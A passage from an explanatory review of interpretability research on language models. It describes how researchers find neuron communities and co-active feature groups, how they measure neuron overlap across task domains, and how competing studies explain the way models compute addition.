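Two neurons get an edge if they appear together in these lists on at least five prompts, with a z-score of at least 8. The minimum count matters because rare neurons can reach a high z-score by coincidence. If two neurons each appear on 100 of the ten million prompts, the expected number of joint appearances by chance is 0.001, so a single joint appearance gives a z-score of 32.

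The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into communities at six resolutions, from 32 to 1,024. The edge weights are z-scores, so the resolution sets a minimum for the average z-score between a community's members. With ten million prompts, a z-score of 32 corresponds to a correlation of 0.01, and 1,024 to 0.32. Shilov and colleagues pooled the communities from all six resolutions because each resolution missed some that others found. They discarded communities of more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons.

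### Three tests for a community

They tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They chose a set of layers containing some of a community's neurons, set various neurons in those layers to zero at the last position, and measured the KL divergence of the resulting prediction from the intact model's.

| Test | Neurons removed from the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
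| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the intact model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to 82%.

If a layer contributes nothing to a prediction, the model does just as well whichever of that layer's neurons remain. The layer test rules out this trivial kind of sufficiency. The attention layers and all other MLP layers run as usual, so a community that passes is sufficient only for what its own layers contribute.

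On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests for at least one layer. The figure was 8.7% for sets of at least four layers and 3.3% for sets of at least twelve. In the last case, the prediction stayed the same when nearly every neuron in twelve or more of the model's 32 layers was removed, at least at the last position. The tests apply to each set as a whole, so a set could include some layers that contribute little.

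Each community had many chances to pass, because Shilov and colleagues tried many sets of layers. They therefore made a baseline by shuffling neurons between communities within each layer, which preserves the communities' sizes and how often each neuron occurs. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. A shuffled community could still pass if it contained one neuron responsible for most of a layer's effect, so some of the real communities' coverage may also come from single neurons rather than the grouping.

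### Influence against activity

The same smaller run included graphs based on other ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer.

| Basis for choosing neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.7% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.9% |

Communities of strongly active neurons did no better than shuffled communities. This is direct evidence that grouping neurons by activity gives different groups from grouping them by influence, and that a group of co-active neurons often has little effect on the prediction being made.

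The comparison favours influence, though, because the tests measure an effect on the next token, which is also what the gradient estimates. A strongly active neuron may affect only later tokens. For example, a neuron that activates on an opening quotation mark might have no effect until the quotation is about to end.

### What the communities do

Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, to sort 5,281 communities from one resolution into eight classes. They gave it up to 100 prompts for each community, with the studied model's predictions before and after the ablation. The last column gives each class's share of the prompts that these communities cover.

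| Class | Communities | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding back a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The researchers warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but individual cases are easy to check. One community of nine neurons in nine layers controls whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". When the researchers ablated it, the model continued "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is". Another promotes "each", but only where "each other" would fit. A third, with seven neurons in four layers, copies names from earlier in the text. Without it, the model wrote "location" instead of repeating the file name "Delta"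 from a passage about malware.

Most communities handle small choices of wording, and few retrieve facts or compute anything. This may be partly due to the method, because frequent behaviours are easier to find, and Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last position of each prompt. If some neurons read a number where it occurs and others use it at the end of the prompt, the method can't find the whole group.

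Leiden also puts each neuron in only one community at each resolution, even if the neuron takes part in two mechanisms. Pooling the resolutions allows some overlap. The communities also depend on the text used to build the graph, so Shilov and colleagues don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups of neurons could explain.

### Six neurons for "an"

The most closely studied community promotes words that start with a vowel after the article "an". For instance, Llama completes "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but gives "crucial" a higher probability once the community is removed. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

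To check the reverse, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. They focused on six of the community's neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These layers contain 86,016 neurons, four of which are always on.

| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
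| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. The six neurons under study were unnecessary on a few prompts, such as those where "an" is part of a common expression like "to give you an example".

Oddly, removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. The other neurons probably push the prediction in the wrong direction once the six are gone, as the heads outside the IOI circuit did.

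To find out how the task is split among the six, the researchers tested every possible subset of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed. In each test, they removed all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
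| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting because the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and can partly replace one another.

As with an OR gate, ablating one neuron at a time would probably miss all six, and their gradients could be small. The method may have found them anyway because it keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, however low their scores are.

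Other communities are organised differently. In the community that copies names, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The graph doesn't distinguish these types of organisation because it records only that neurons are often influential together. Shilov and colleagues expect some communities to be circuits whose neurons carry out successive steps and others to reinforce the same direction repeatedly, but telling them apart will take more experiments like this one.

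### Swapping countries and questions

Deng and colleagues first grouped co-active SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and only then intervened on the groups. The few groups with a large effect on the output often had a recognisable role.

For a prompt asking for the capital of China, one group represented China and another represented the request for a capital. The intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Ablating the China group made other capitals the top answers, led by Madrid at 39%. Ablating the capital group reduced "Beijing" to 6%, behind "the" and "China". Questions about China's capital and its currency yielded the same China group.

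The researchers then ablated one group while amplifying another. To amplify a group, they raised its features' activations by a fraction of the highest values seen earlier. When they ablated the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". When they replaced both the country and the relation, it answered a question about China's currency with "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria.

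The table shows how often the model gave the intended wrong answer. In the translation task, the concept is the English word and the relation is the target language. In the verb task, the model has to give a related form, such as a synonym or the past tense.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
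| Changes to 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These prompts had different wording from the ones used to find the groups, so the groups don't depend on one phrasing. When groups from the country task were ablated, the model also still correctly answered questions about other countries and relations. The verb groups were much less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%.

The verb task also had the clearest failures, as amplifying the groups for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never made the model switch to that relation. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle these relations, because the relations apply to many different words and don't favour any fixed set of tokens.

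It is less clear how much the co-activation graph contributed to the successes. Deng and colleagues still achieved 83%, 83% and 75% on the country task using only the most influential feature for each country and relation. A closer comparison would use the same number of features, chosen only because they are active on the word "China".

Deng and colleagues also relied heavily on manual choice to select the groups. For the country task, they ablated candidate groups and picked those whose ablation changed the answers in the most suitable way. For the other tasks, they merged several groups. The results show that useful groups were among the candidates, but not that co-activation alone can identify them. Deng and colleagues think a simple algorithm could replace the manual choice.

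The ablations are also better evidence of how the model normally works than the amplifications are. If amplifying a group makes the model output "Abuja", the group can produce that answer, but the model may normally produce it another way.

### Neurons shared between tasks

Researchers can also start from known tasks and test whether similar tasks rely on the same neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain, although many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner.

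Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that changes the answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that most supported the right answer. They measured the overlap between these sets with the Jaccard index.

The average index was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks from the same domain share about 460 of them and two from different domains about 120. Two random sets would share about two neurons. The domains differ clearly but aren't fully separate, and even related tasks share only a minority of their top neurons. When the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap alone, the four clusters largely matched the four domains.

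Each ablation replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model ran a different task. The replacement activations came from the second task's alternative prompt, which calls for a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop within domain | Drop in other domains |
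|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

Formal reasoning contributes heavily to the overall average of 25.9 points because it supplies about two-thirds of the pairs within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be 19 points. Eight of the formal tasks are also close variants of one another, so they would be expected to share neurons. These eight cover every combination of operation (addition and subtraction, or multiplication and division), how many numbers are involved (two or three) and format (symbols or words).

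The size of the drops also depends on the replacement values, which push the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with mean ablation, which only removes information. The drops within a domain shrank to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and just under 2 for the other two domains, but were still larger than the drops in other domains. Giving a task's top neurons misleading values can therefore cause errors on related tasks, but the model can usually do those tasks without the information these neurons carry.

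The separation is also mostly confined to the most influential neurons. Overlap within domains was 4.3 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.1% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Han and colleagues point out that some of this decline is inevitable, because larger sets overlap more by chance.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, had found a more mixed result using circuits of attention heads and MLP layers. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with five that require, for example, reasoning or factual knowledge. Circuits for the two kinds of task had little in common, but so did circuits for different tasks about form. Even so, a circuit for one task about form did better on the others than on tasks of the second kind.

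This is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that language tasks share neurons, since the two studies used different components and tasks. For example, three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement between a noun and a word like "this" or "those".

### Shared reasoning or shared format

Tasks in the same domain often have similar prompts, which could make them share neurons even if they don't involve the same reasoning. Han and colleagues' main control was GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the others. If the prompts alone produced the pattern, it should appear in GPT-2 too. It appeared only weakly, and mostly because of the language tasks. Without them, overlap within domains was 1.6 times the overlap across domains, which was borderline statistically significant.

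However, GPT-2 is a weak control for prompt format. In the reasoning tasks, it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair, so there was little correct behaviour for any neuron to support. A larger model could have neurons that handle a particular prompt format but become useful only when the model can do the task.

The researchers also checked whether similarity between prompts could explain the overlap. They clustered the tasks using four measures of similarity between the prompts' words or meanings, and none recovered the domains as well as neuron overlap did. The best measure, which compares whole sentences, scored 0.39 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while neuron overlap scored 0.78. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for this measure, but the effect was much smaller than when they controlled for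 any of the other three. None of the four measures was designed to detect a shared format.

Format is a particular concern for physical reasoning because seven of its nine tasks use the same template. Each gives two solved examples and a new case, which the model has to answer with one of two labels, such as "floats" or "sinks". Pairs of these seven tasks account for 21 of the domain's 36 task pairs. Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples.

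Attribution patching removes part of this problem. Both prompts in a pair contain the same solved examples, so a neuron that only recognises the template scores zero. But the activation of a neuron that helps turn a conclusion into one of the two labels would differ between the prompts, so the neuron could be important for all seven tasks without representing anything about physics.

Format may matter less than this suggests. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3-8B the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons that were important in all three formats. When the model got a calculation wrong as symbols but right in another format, they copied these neurons' activations from the correct run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions,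 while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. The neurons are in later layers and probably already carry the answer, so the copying may simply supply it. Even then, it works only if the neurons represent the answer in much the same way in each format.

In Li and Subramani's study, the neuron circuits for the two ARC science sets overlapped little with the circuit for the questions about colours, although all three tasks are multiple-choice. A shared format was therefore not enough to make two tasks share many neurons, at least in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

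Neither result concerns physical or social reasoning. Han and colleagues' tasks would allow a more direct test. Pairing each of the seven physical tasks that use the template with each of the three social tasks that have solved examples gives 21 pairs with similar formats but different domains. Pairing the same seven with each of the two remaining physical tasks gives 14 pairs with the same domain but different formats. If format explains the overlap, tasks paired in the first set should share more neurons than those paired in the second.

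## Addition as seen by each method

Addition is a convenient task for comparing the methods, because every problem has one right answer and a researcher can test all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers have studied it through learned features, single neurons, causal subspaces and graphs. Depending on the method, they have described the computation as a pair of parallel paths, a bag of heuristics or a set of waves.

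### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They used an attribution graph made from the features of a cross-layer transcoder. To work out what each feature does, they plotted its activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The attribution graph has two main paths.

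| Path | Feature for one number | Feature for the pair | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer even though the estimate is slightly off. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before.

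The feature for "ending in 6 plus ending in 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ending in 9 plus ending in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature does part of the addition, because the last digit changed from 5 to 8, as expected for 9 + 9.

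The features for pairs may partly reflect how a transcoder works, though. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total is above a threshold. A feature that detects a sum of 5 has to activate on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. If each number contributes separately, the first two pairs have the same combined total as the last two. So if both of the right pairs are above the threshold, at least one of the wrong pairs must be too. Such features therefore can't detect a sum in one step and need intermediate features for particular pairs. A gated neuron doesn't have this restriction because it multiplies two quantities.

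### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that Llama3-8B uses for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They patched in activations from unrelated arithmetic prompts, first for whole attention heads and MLP layers and then for single neurons. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. In each of these layers, 200 neurons, about 1.4% of the layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness.

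The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of those numbers. It therefore helps the model answer "226 − 68 =", but can't single out 158 on its own. Other neurons activate when a number has a certain remainder, such as when the first number is even, or a certain digit pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics. They conclude that the model adds up small contributions from many unrelated heuristics, rather than memorising every answer or following a general algorithm.

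To classify the neurons, the researchers compared the prompts that activate each one most strongly with the prompts that each heuristic covers. An overlap of 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one heuristic. The 91% figure is less impressive than it seems because the researchers defined the heuristics after looking at neurons, and the algorithm tried many versions of each, including 83 remainders for each number and for the result.

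The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. The model still got most answers right, as expected if several heuristics support each answer. The prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics.

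### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?". They compared such questions about months, weekdays and hours with ordinary sums. For each task, they used optimisation to find a small subspace of the residual stream (up to 16 directions) that carries one piece of information. They counted a subspace as successful if patching in its value from another prompt changed the answer as predicted. Makelov and colleagues' warning about optimised directions applies less to the residual stream than to the neurons of an MLP layer.

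Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could change the starting month this way more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could change the answer itself almost every time. This suggests that the MLP combines the starting month with the number of months to add.

The model answers questions about months by ordinary addition. When the researchers patched the answer's subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, which is six plus eight, August being the eighth month. Across all the questions about months, the patched model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and this patch never made it more likely to name a month. For questions about months that the model got wrong, patching still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model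 had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Engels found circles for months and weekdays, which suggested that a model might add months by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the starting month but could not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had done the addition.

To identify the neurons responsible, they measured how much of each neuron's output vector w lies in the subspace for the answer:

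score = length of w's projection onto the subspace / length of w

A random vector would score about 0.06 for a subspace of 16 directions. In layer 18, 28 of the 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4 for addition, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. Sixteen neurons passed the same threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

The table shows the model's accuracy after various changes to layer 18. In the questions about time, the amount to add is at most one full cycle.

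| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

With only the 28 neurons kept, the model made most of its mistakes when both numbers were large, so the set probably leaves out some neurons that matter for large sums.

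### Adding with waves

As the sum increases, the activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls like a wave. The neurons form six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to its own plane in the residual stream, where it represents the sum as an angle:

angle = 360° × sum / period

For 18 + 4, the angle in the plane for period 10 is 72°, ignoring full turns. That angle fits 2, 12, 22 and so on. The angle for period 20 narrows these down to 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the angle for period 50 leaves only 22 and 122. Since all six periods divide 100, two sums that differ by 100 have the same angle in every plane. This may be why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14.

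The output vectors of the neurons in a group point in different directions within the plane. Their contributions add up to a vector that points roughly towards the answer, so no single neuron has to give the right angle. Groups with short periods make the answer more precise. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with a period of 2, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or even when it was odd.

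Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had suggested that models combine angles using the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they could not isolate this step in a model. The identity requires multiplication, which a gated neuron can do. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting time through one of their two input vectors and mainly the number of hours to add through the other, as they would if they were computing such products. In ordinary sums, however, both vectors read both numbers, so it's less clear how the neurons combine them there.

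### The addition community

The studies so far all began with arithmetic prompts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* began with millions of ordinary texts and a graph of neurons that are often influential together. One of the resulting communities has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and supports addition. In one text, 40 of 43 active cases are at the border, and the model has to fill in the number of remaining cases. It gives "three" a probability of 88%, but when the community is removed, it gives "four" a probability of 65%. Shilov and colleagues found the community without looking for addition, which is good evidence that the model has reusable neurons for it.

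They also tested whether their influence score could find the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified. For each task, they ranked the neurons in layer 18 by average influence over 256 prompts and took the top 40.

| Task | Known neurons among the top 40 |
|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 |
| Hours | 20 of 26 |
| Months | 13 of 16 |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 |

Forty randomly chosen neurons would include fewer than one of the 28 on average. The agreement is reassuring because one method selects neurons by where they write and the other by how much they affect the prediction. But this test covers only the influence score, not the step that sorts neurons into communities.

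That step could easily split up neurons that add numbers together. The method keeps only five neurons per layer on each prompt, so the 28 can never all appear at once. Waves are also a problem for correlation-based graphs. Over a full range of sums, waves with periods of 2 and 5 have zero correlation, as do two waves with a period of 5 that are a quarter of a cycle apart. A graph built from arithmetic prompts could therefore miss links within a group as well as between groups. On ordinary text, the same neurons might be strongly linked simply because they all respond to numbers.

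Shilov and colleagues also found a separate community of 42 neurons for multiplication. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, however, pairs of operators shared about 70% of their important neurons on average. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the community algorithm can't put a shared neuron in both communities at the same resolution.

### Rival explanations or different levels of detail

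Each method gives a different part of the picture.

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | The steps from the two numbers to the answer on one prompt | Which neurons carry out the steps |
| Patching single neurons | What each neuron responds to and which answers it promotes | Whether the neurons' contributions are coordinated |
| Causal subspaces | How neurons in one layer jointly represent the sum | How later layers turn the sum into a word |
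| Neuron communities | That a small group helps with addition in ordinary text | What each member of the group does |

Some of the disagreement is only about labels. A neuron whose activation follows a wave with a period of 5 may be most active when the sum is divisible by 5. Nikankin and colleagues' algorithm could then label it a heuristic for multiples of 5, while Feucht and colleagues would call it part of a wave. The two paths in Haiku are also fairly consistent with the waves, since periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit and longer periods give the approximate size.

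Differences between models can't be the main reason the descriptions differ, because Nikankin and colleagues also found heuristics in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found waves. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the most important 1% of neurons, which were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. They then replaced each neuron's value before the nonlinearity with a formula made of waves and straight lines, which preserved about 75% of the performance. The formula captures most of what these neurons do, but they may also do something else.

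Some details probably depend on the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their wave-based representation of the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models, and they suspect Llama's gated neurons are the reason. All three models treat a small number as a single token, but Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so it needs an extra step to combine them. It's less clear whether Haiku's features for pairs of digits come from the model or from the transcoder. Arora and colleagues repeated the transcoder study of the Dallas question using a Llama model's neurons. A similar study of addition would help answer this if it compared a transcoder with neurons from the same model.

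The bag-of-heuristics and wave accounts disagree mainly about whether the neurons' contributions are coordinated. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron follows its own rule, and the model outputs the right answer because that answer fits the most rules or gets the strongest support. In the wave account, a neuron's contribution is useful only when combined with those of other neurons that write to the same plane.

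The change in the prediction from 1995 to 1998 fits both accounts, so it doesn't settle this. Swapping one digit rule for another changes the last digit from 5 to 8, and so does turning the angle for period 10 by 108°. Feucht and colleagues' attempt to steer the model with waves is more informative. They could usually move the average prediction to the intended answer by setting the angles to those of a different sum. But they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, and the method largely failed on some prompts, including "Three months after January".

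Larger sums would give a simple test of whether a neuron is periodic or responds to a single range. A neuron with a period of 100 that activates when the sum is 50 should also activate at 150, 250 and 350, whereas a neuron for the range from 40 to 60 should not. Feucht and colleagues' sums went up to only 200, which is too few cycles to tell the two apart reliably. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't look like a wave with a period of 100 or less, because such a wave would also be high between 50 and 80.

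Both accounts could be right about different layers. The neuron for 150 to 180 is in layer 24, while the 28 neurons are in layer 18. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP layers 14 to 18 mostly build the representation of the sum, and later MLP layers mostly turn it into an answer. Llama might likewise add with waves in layer 18, then use ranges and digit patterns to choose the token.

To find out, researchers could replace the activations of the important neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, first with a wave fitted to some of the sums and then with a yes-or-no rule that has the same number of parameters. They would measure the model's accuracy after each replacement on sums they hadn't used for fitting. If waves did better in layer 18 and rules did better in layer 24, the two accounts would describe successive steps of the same computation. If rules did at least as well in layer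 18, there would be little reason to think that the model adds with angles.
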